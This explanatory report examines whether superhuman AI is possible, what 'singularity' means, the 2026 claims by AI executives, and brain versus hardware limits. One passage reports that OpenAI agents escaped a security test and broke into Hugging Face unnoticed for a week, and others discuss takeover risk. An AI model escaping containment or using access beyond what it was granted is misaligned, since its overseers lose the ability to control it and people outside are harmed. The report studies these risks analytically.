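# Is superhuman intelligence possible, and do conclusions about power depend on a singularity?

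## The two questions and the terms they depend on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an AI system, that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period when technology, especially AI, advances too fast for people to follow or control. Writers have linked the two ideas since 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design machines cleverer than itself. In much of the current debate over AI, people still treat these two ideas and the fear that AI will take power away from humans as a single issue.

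This report covers two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether anything can be more intelligent than humans, and if so by how much. The second is whether the conclusions people draw about AI and power (a takeover by machines, a concentration of power in few hands, upheaval in the economy) depend on a singularity or already follow from weaker premises.

Even if minds far better than ours are possible, they could arrive over a century of ordinary engineering, each system slightly better than the one before, with no runaway. Power could shift even if nothing can think much better than a gifted person, because a government that can run ten million competent artificial officials depends less on the cooperation of human ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view. In 2017 he called the singularity "preposterous" and in the same remarks warned that people would give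 AI tools more authority than the tools warrant. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) mentions a more modest case from a study in the journal *Science*, in which swarms of AI bots could threaten democracy through coordinated disinformation, without superintelligence.

### Superhuman, human-level, superintelligent

A system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best humans, whatever else it can or cannot do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. So being superhuman at a task is not evidence of general ability. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, as saying in the summer of 2026, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Almost anyone can accept the first sentence, but it gives very little support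 to the conclusion he draws from it.

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as competent people. The press usually calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people use that term for quite different levels of ability. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took AGI to mean AI at least as good as the best human, and checked current systems against ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier. By his count they could do two at most. Huang and Marcus can both be right if they mean different things by AGI. The competent worker is probably the better standard for questions about power, because ministries, firms and armies rely mostly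 on competent people and only occasionally on the best in the world.

Superintelligence is a much stronger notion. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the definition that most writers now use: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's definition, Bostrom's allows for a few things that people still do better. Both definitions concern only performance, so a machine could meet them without being conscious or resembling a human mind. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the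 proof holds up, the model is superhuman at an important task, but a single result falls well short of meeting either definition.

It is less clear whom the machine has to outperform. Good compared it with individuals. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, offered a far higher bar, saying that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people put together "would certainly count". No individual can design an airliner or run a central bank alone, but organisations do both, so a machine that outthinks every single person might still be less capable than a well-run institution.

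Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. A copy of a human mind running a million times faster would get through a year of thought in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group of people. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, on a similar idea. He wondered what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously". The copies would qualify as a collective superintelligence only if they divided the work and coordinated well, and they may not do much better than a single copy if they all make the same mistakes.

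A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, and the standard comparison is between people and chimpanzees. Language and long-range planning give people thoughts that a chimpanzee would presumably not reach by thinking faster, and a quality superintelligence would have a comparable advantage over people. Someone who doubts that any such step exists can still accept the speed and collective forms, because they require only human-level thinking and enough hardware. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the whole comparison. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

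### What "singularity" means

The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the term "singularity" to this discussion. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The term has since acquired several meanings, and a person can accept some and reject others.

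Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could keep improving. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI researchers now call the loop that drives it recursive self-improvement. The argument gives a reason to expect that capability would keep rising after people stop contributing, but it doesn't show that the rise would be explosive, because each new machine might take longer to design than the one before.

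Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a point beyond which people cannot predict events. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that once something smarter than people shapes events, people must discard the models they use to predict them. He expected this to happen fast. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes his prediction of an "intellectual runaway" that would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution. But the limit on prediction does not depend on speed, because if forecasters cannot anticipate a mind much smarter than their own, that remains true even if it takes fifty years to arrive.

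The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" for the outcome of a long acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated exponential trends in technology to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. His curve has no break in it, because an exponential doubles at a constant interval, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter have pointed out that it has no "knee" where it suddenly turns upward. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote of a rupture in history, and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his version as an unmistakable break. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that Kurzweil's method conflicts with Good's and Vinge's accounts, because it extends existing trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Good expected a jump and Vinge expected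 forecasts to fail.

In the strict mathematical sense, a quantity has a singularity if it grows without limit as time approaches some finite date. For example, 1/(*T* − *t*) grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *T*, and at *T* it requires division by zero. Exponential growth, however steep, doesn't produce a singularity because the quantity remains finite at every finite date.

Everyday definitions of the singularity tend to combine these meanings. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral (*SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, 2026) that the term often refers to the point where AI systems improve themselves so rapidly that progress becomes difficult to predict, understand or control. This definition includes a mechanism, a speed, a limit on prediction and a loss of control.

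### The announcements of 2026

Several heads of AI companies said during 2026 that the singularity had begun or was near. In Shivam's chronology, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on May 20 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Musk wrote on July 22 that "We are in the Singularity", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same claim on a podcast released three days later. Clark also said this in October, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

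Musk and Altman do not appear to mean the same thing by "singularity". Axios notes that Musk had been making his claim since January. The Star reports that in the same month he forecast AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027. So, as he uses the term, the singularity came before the machine that Good thought would set it off. Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, described a gradual change that people would come to find routine. It mentioned a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement but said this was different from a system that updates its own code autonomously. Fortune (2025) placed him in the "slow", or at least "slowish", camp on takeoff, the field's word for the stage at which AI starts to improve itself.

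Clark's lecture shows how broadly the word "singularity" can be used. He said that "the singularity is here", but the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* that he also said the technology remains under human control. He cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country but far from unlimited growth.

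In his reply, reported in The Week, Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing returns, may notice nothing unusual. If the singularity is likewise undetectable from inside, Altman could not know that it had happened, and neither could anyone else who wanted to announce it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, because they do not keep learning. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

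Good's meaning is easier to check, because outsiders can look at who does the research, and by that meaning the announcements were premature. In August 2026 Axios found that humans still chose the goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that even Altman did not believe the threshold had been crossed, since Altman had estimated that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

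Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word, and then tried several definitions himself. He wrote that people have not merged with computers, can still see some way into the future, and can switch the systems off. He also emphasized that some companies boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired. That counts against the promise of an age of abundance but hardly bears on Good's mechanism, which could run inside a few laboratories while payrolls stayed the same. His point about switching systems off is weakened by the fact that people have to notice a problem first. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Marcus called the episode a drill that humans had started with the usual safeguards off, but TechCentral observed that nobody intervened for a week because nobody knew. Marcus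 ruled out superintelligence this decade but not later, and he thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer description.

### Level and rate

Level means how capable AI is, and rate means how fast its capability grows. Superintelligence is a level, while an intelligence explosion and a singularity in the mathematical sense are claims about rate.

People often offer evidence about one question as evidence about the other. Shivam reports figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures the longest task, in human working time, that an AI agent has at least even odds of completing. That length rose from about four minutes for a model from March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. The twelve-hour figure is evidence about the level AI has reached, while the increase is evidence about the rate of progress, which could fall to zero without lowering that level. The same article reports that the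 gap between Anthropic's frontier models shrank from 444 days to an average of about 60. This is evidence only about the rate of releases, which companies can raise without making any model much better.

Level and rate combine in four ways.

| | Gradual growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI takes on most cognitive work over decades, and people have time to see it coming | AI research speeds itself up, then stalls near human ability, and capable systems appear within months |
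| AI far above human level | Superintelligence arrives through many ordinary improvements; Altman's "gentle" version belongs here | Good's intelligence explosion |

An intelligence explosion could stall near human level if self-improvement worked well at first and then reached a limit. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to neuroscience, has argued that a self-improving system must run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, so that we would "end up in the same place" a little sooner. Arguments about how quickly a system improves cannot establish how intelligent it would be when it reached those limits.

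Rate still matters a great deal for power, because it determines how much warning people get and how much of an advantage a head start gives. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead of its rivals has systems about 1.4 times as capable as theirs. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. Deployment is a third factor, separate from level and rate. Axios points out that even a rapid explosion in capability inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems.

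### The conclusions about power

A takeover means that AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. According to CBS News, Tegmark put the chance of losing control over the next few decades at "way above 50%" if nothing restrains a race to build billions of superintelligent robots. His estimate allows for AI's intelligence to rise gradually over that period. It doesn't cover human-level systems, and it would take a separate argument to show whether they could also take over if there were enough of them and people had given them enough access.

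The danger in a concentration of power comes from who the machines obey. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned in September 2026 of superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". He assumed superintelligence, but a ruler who wants to do without the cooperation of soldiers and clerks might need only machines that can replace them.

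Economic disruption covers lost jobs, falling wages and a shift of income from workers to the people who own the machines. It is the clearest example of an outcome that could happen without a singularity. The writer Martin Ford argued in 2009 that machines far less advanced than a singularity would require could take over most routine jobs, and that the resulting unemployment might even remove the incentive to build the more advanced ones.

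## Why brains suggest that better minds are possible

Most of these conclusions need machines that at least match people, and some need machines that surpass them. The usual reason for thinking such machines possible is that human brains already exist. Writers on AI call this an existence proof, because a single actual case settles whether something is possible. The harder part is the step from minds as good as ours to better ones. In full, the argument runs:

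1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce human-level intelligence.
2. What one physical system does, another can do if someone arranges it suitably.
3. Nothing indicates that the brain is the best possible system for thinking.
4. So a better system is probably possible.

The conclusion includes the word "probably" because premise 3 is only that we have no evidence of a limit, which is weaker than having evidence that there is no limit.

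### What the premises require

Hardly any scientists deny that brains are physical, though many other people do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, repeats a standard objection to their view. A non-physical mind would have to cause physical events, such as the firing of a neuron, and anyone who discovered such an influence would have good reason to call it new physics. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is somewhat sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for non-physical processes that steer the brain and that no machine could reproduce. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

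Computer science gives some support to premise 2. A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can. Fox supports the thesis by arguing that, as far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical process. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. So a computer could compute whatever the brain computes. Nobody can prove the thesis, and it would hold even if the simulation took far too long to be practical. The exponential slowdown matters less if, as most neuroscientists suppose, thinking doesn't depend on delicate quantum effects.

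Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, concedes that people are already near the limit at some tasks. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no superintelligence could do much better at choosing lunch from a menu. At other tasks, such as the board game Go, there is plainly room to do better than people, and a machine could do even the simple tasks faster or more cheaply. The group says it has seen no careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks. But there are reasons to expect that evolution left some, since brains had to run on the food our ancestors could find and babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution happened to have reached the upper limit of intelligence recently.

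AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI has to do nearly every kind of cognitive work, which no single person can do. If each brain has room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could take up any career would need much more storage than a brain and might cost more to run. One brain therefore doesn't prove that human-level AI is possible at the price of one brain. To address this, AI Impacts takes the whole human population as the example and counts only the labour of the person who does a task as the cost of that task. This seems fair, since an employer who needs a tax lawyer pays only for that lawyer's work. A machine that merely matched the competent specialist in every field would have a breadth that no person has ever had.

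Something can be physically possible and still out of reach. The water of Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, so that arrangement is possible, but nobody may ever be able to recreate it. Parents make new brains without designing them, so reproduction doesn't show that engineers could build a different kind of mind. AI Impacts thinks that the obstacles to recreating Niagara, which are describing the arrangement and putting every particle in place, don't apply to AI. It says little about why, but one good reason is that recreating the waterfall requires one exact arrangement, while someone building a mind can use any design that performs well enough.

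The group uses "superhuman AI" to mean AI systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Such systems would be much less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence, so the group's conclusion is more modest than the term suggests.

### Equivalence, extension, amplification

Chalmers tried to argue all the way to superintelligence in three steps. In the first, which he calls equivalence, people build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. In the second, extension, that leads to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. In the third, amplification, that leads to AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

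He gives two arguments for equivalence. One is that people will learn to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to get roughly the same behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second argument assumes that evolution did not need enormous luck. Luck is difficult to rule out, because any species that wonders about its origins must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens. If luck did play a large part, human-level minds would still be possible, but finding a way to build them could take a very long time.

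Extension assumes that human-level AI will come, directly or indirectly, from what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction produces human-level minds but isn't extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar weakness, since a perfect emulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that the human level is a peak with no easy path upward, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly that level. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit on machines matched the level that human evolution has reached.

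Amplification needs a much stronger assumption, the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. The existence of brains is not evidence for either pattern.

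Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis fairly plausible. He points out that Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing designed the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is suggestive at best, since Turing also had the mathematics of his day. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, though he shows that the argument could use a narrower ability, such as programming, if that ability can be used to improve itself and other abilities improve with it.

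Every step also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life may end first. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, but one can agree with him and still think that something better than a brain is possible.

### What machines could have that brains lack

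Bostrom's book lists ten advantages of digital minds, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) is a similar survey. The advantages differ in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, compares intelligence to baking, where one way to be better is to bake a cake faster, though the cake may taste no better. Much of machines' advantage over brains is likewise in speed, which doesn't necessarily improve the quality of their thinking.

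| Advantage | What it allows | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster components | The same thoughts in less time | Speed |
| No fatigue or ageing | More working hours | Speed |
| Copying | Many workers from one trained mind | Numbers |
| Common goals | Copies that work together without bargaining | Numbers |
| Shared memory | One copy learns, the others load the result | Numbers, perhaps better thinking |
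| Larger working memory | More considerations in view at once | Perhaps better thinking |
| Editing | Trying out changes and keeping those that help | Perhaps better thinking |
| New mental modules | Dedicated machinery for code or engineering | Perhaps better thinking |

Speed is the most certain of these advantages, because electronic parts already run millions of times faster than neurons. Sotala notes that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thought each year. But speed multiplies whatever ability is already there. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has objected that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that brain emulation undermines this objection, presumably because the mind being sped up would be human. That seems right, but it only shows that a human mind could run faster.

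Adding processors speeds up a task only to the extent that the task can run in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When 95 per cent of the task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under twenty times faster. Sotala suggests that the extra processors might instead act like a larger working memory, so that a mind could follow more trains of thought at once. People can hold only four or five items in mind, and Bostrom thinks a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that we have to work through laboriously. As evidence, Sotala cites the correlation between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This is only a correlation, though, and sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours.

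Copying saves the two or three decades that it takes to raise and train a person. Copies could also share what they learn afterwards. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies of a program synchronise their databases, and each then knows everything that any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have. Whether shared memory improves thinking probably depends on what one copy can do with all that knowledge. A specialist in both virology and materials science might see something that two specialists exchanging emails would miss.

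Editing is perhaps the most promising route to better thinking. A digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself with small changes, test them and keep the ones that improved. Sotala mentions a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Better algorithms can thus improve performance much more than faster hardware, though a planning problem is much narrower than a mind.

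Adding new modules to a mind is more speculative. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier than geometry because we have neural machinery dedicated to it. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive two differently written programs as the same algorithm, much as we see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. Such a sense would improve how a programmer understands code as well as how fast they work.

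The distinction between faster thinking and better thinking seems worth keeping, though it can be doubted. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) defends the idea that the human level is special because a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can. A forum comment titled *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asks whether a quality superintelligence would then be just a radically faster human. In theory perhaps it would. But a person carrying out one step a second would need over 30,000 years for a trillion steps, and might never understand the result, so for every practical purpose they would lack the ability. Speed and numbers may be enough to matter even if the quality of thought stays the same. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that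 physics permits sleepless geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves, before anyone improves the quality of their thought.

### Gödel and complex systems

Some critics deny that machines can reach even the human level. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961 from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version of the argument. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". According to Lucas, a reasoning machine is a formal system, and people can see that its Gödel sentence is true although the machine cannot prove it. He concluded that no machine can do everything a human mind does.

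The usual logical reply is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent one proves every sentence. Nobody could check the consistency of a system as complicated as a human mind, and people contradict themselves all the time. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, mentions a shorter reply, which is to ask why the argument doesn't rule out humans as well. Chalmers instead grants the conclusion for the sake of argument. Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture, but he accepts that these processes are physical. If so, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Penrose has to reject the physical Church–Turing thesis, but premise 2 doesn't depend on that thesis. Premise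 2 requires only that some other physical system, computer or not, could do the job.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raised a different objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the brain and nervous system as a complex system, whose parts and interactions keep changing and whose behaviour depends on its context. They argue that mathematicians cannot write equations that predict such a system, and that machine learning cannot predict it either, because its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. They conclude that a computer can never have human-level intelligence, because it can only run mathematical models.

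One reply is that people could build something that performs as well as a brain without being able to predict a brain. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next year, yet their models can produce realistic weather. An emulation would only have to behave as some competent person might, not predict what a certain person will say next Tuesday. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a model trained on the past can't handle a lifetime of new situations. The dispute then becomes an empirical one about how well learning carries over to new cases. In 2019 they argued that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality", even with machine learning. Chatbots have since become so fluent that this claim now depends largely on what "full generality" means.

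### Whether a designer can surpass itself

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software library, objected that no intelligent being has ever designed one smarter than itself. He argued that a human brain cannot do it alone, so there is no reason to think that a slightly superhuman AI could. But he accepted the conclusion of the existence-proof argument, that superhuman AI is possible, and disputed only what would happen afterwards. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI".

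Evolution is the simplest counterexample to the idea that a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes, because it produced us without any intelligence. But it took hundreds of millions of years and didn't design anything in the usual sense. Chollet's own point about civilisation is a better answer. If many people together can design a mind better than any of their own, many such minds together could presumably design an even better one. People still dispute whether a single AI could do this alone and quickly.

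MIRI thinks AI could become more intelligent than people, and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. But Go has exact rules and a winner who is known immediately, and research on minds has neither. MIRI also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. The result suggests that human groups pool their thinking badly. That is a reason to expect less from large numbers of copies of an AI, though the copies might communicate better than people do.

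Chollet also argued that if the brain were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. MIRI replies that all humans have nearly the same brain. If a complex mental ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the ability. So even Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that others lack, and the narrow range among humans is poor evidence about the range among possible minds. MIRI also infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the past few million years that extra brain size brought increasing returns during that time. This doesn't show that the returns would continue in brains larger than ours, but it doesn't suggest a ceiling either.

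Chollet argues that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, in its books and tools, and very little in the individual brain. MIRI answers that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites Bostrom's point that animals fail to reach human abilities even after intensive training by people. These animals have access to human culture but can't use most of it, so a lack of culture can't explain the whole difference, and some of it must be in the brain.

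A mathematical argument related to Chollet's objection appears in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), which measures a machine's intelligence by the ordinals it knows, where ordinals are numbers that continue the count past infinity. Suppose a designer knows the complete program of its creation and also knows that everything the creation knows is true. The designer can then work out an ordinal larger than any its creation knows, and so counts as more intelligent. The proof works for idealised machines, but real engineers do not know that all of a trained AI system's beliefs are true, and usually they know that some are false. The paper also leaves open the case in which several designers collaborate, which is how people build AI.

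### How far, how soon, at what cost

The premises would be just as true if the best possible mind were only slightly better than ours. Sotala separates how far AI could surpass people from how easily it could do so. He accepts that noise and complexity limit what any mind can predict, and so may limit even a superhuman mind's advantage, but he sees no reason to think people are particularly close to those limits.

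The premises also don't give a date. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based this on the state of the algorithms and the field's long record of failed predictions, not on the existence of brains.

Cost is at least as uncertain. In 2012, Sotala cited estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain in real time that differed by a factor of ten million, and an AI that did not imitate the brain might need far less. AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, which would justify spending a great deal on hardware. But a machine that matched every specialist on Earth could still cost more per hour than they do.

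## How much room physics leaves above the human brain

Brains show that human-level minds are possible, but not how much better a mind could be. Physics gives part of the answer, because any mind needs energy, space and time to think, and physicists can calculate the most computation that a given amount of each could support.

### What limits a brain

According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy a resting body burns. A newborn's brain uses 65 per cent. A larger brain would need more food and a wider birth canal. The blood would also have to carry away more heat, because nearly all the energy the brain uses ends up as heat.

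Even if evolution solved those problems, a bigger brain would have longer axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others. Signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. Thicker axons also take up more room. If the bundle of axons between the brain's two halves thickened enough to prevent any extra delay, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear.

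Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have gone some way in this direction. The human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent with that many neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain.

But noise limits how far neurons can shrink. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and random heat can flip a valve open or shut. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidents make no difference. In a thin one, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six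 false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons* puts the range where noise is a problem a little lower, below 100 nanometres, while *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but neurons would then spend more energy on opening them. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information* calculates that very small cell compartments also lack room for the mitochondria that would have to power their signals.

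Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, notes that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet their circuits for vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. This may mean that evolution has little left to improve, or only that the arrangement suits neurons, which all these animals' brains are built from. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do, but expects each addition to bring a smaller gain.

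The case that neurons are near their limit seems fairly good, but that limit doesn't apply to intelligence in general. A machine's size isn't constrained by a birth canal, it doesn't have to find its own food, and its signals don't depend on proteins that are disturbed by heat. Engineers can also replace a part that has stopped improving, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old. In 2011 Scientific American expected transistors to become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, because one boron atom more or less would change their behaviour. Chipmakers have since changed the transistor's shape so that it depends much less on such atoms. Transistors will also reach limits, because every signalling device has to trade energy against noise, but their limits are different from those of neurons.

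### Neurons and transistors

Electronic parts are much faster and smaller than neurons, though each comparison leaves something out.

| | Neurons | Electronics | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | About 100 signals a second, several hundred in some cells | Billions of switches a second | A neuron combines thousands of inputs, while a transistor only turns on or off |
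| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre | The finest wires on a chip are much slower than fibre |
| Size | Axons at least 150 to 200 nanometres wide, cell bodies far wider | Transistors tens of nanometres across | It takes many transistors to do one neuron's work |

A transistor that switches a billion times a second is ten million times faster than a neuron that sends 100 signals a second. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for 1,000 consecutive transistor steps per neuron signal, which reduces the speed advantage to a factor of 10,000. Those steps cover only passing on the signal, not working out whether the neuron should fire. The authors concede that nobody knows how many transistors that calculation would take, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand consecutive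 steps.

Even the smaller ratio assumes that the machine has enough circuits to work on every neuron at once, as a brain does. The number of circuits needed depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and gave his estimates in operations per second, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million billion, are probably enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

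The range is so wide because neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's detail matters. Carlsmith works out what it would take to calculate when each of 10¹¹ neurons fires:

- One operation per neuron every hundredth of a second comes to 10¹³ a second.
- A simple model of a firing neuron needs 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ a second for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷.
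- An artificial neural network that imitates one very detailed neuron needs ten million operations per millisecond, or about 10²¹.

Counting parts can easily overestimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith tries the same method on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. It has 20 billion transistors and about a billion clock ticks a second, so someone who didn't understand the chip might estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It performs about 10¹⁴, 200,000 times fewer. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower brain estimates stronger, though neuroscientists might be missing processes that would raise the estimate.

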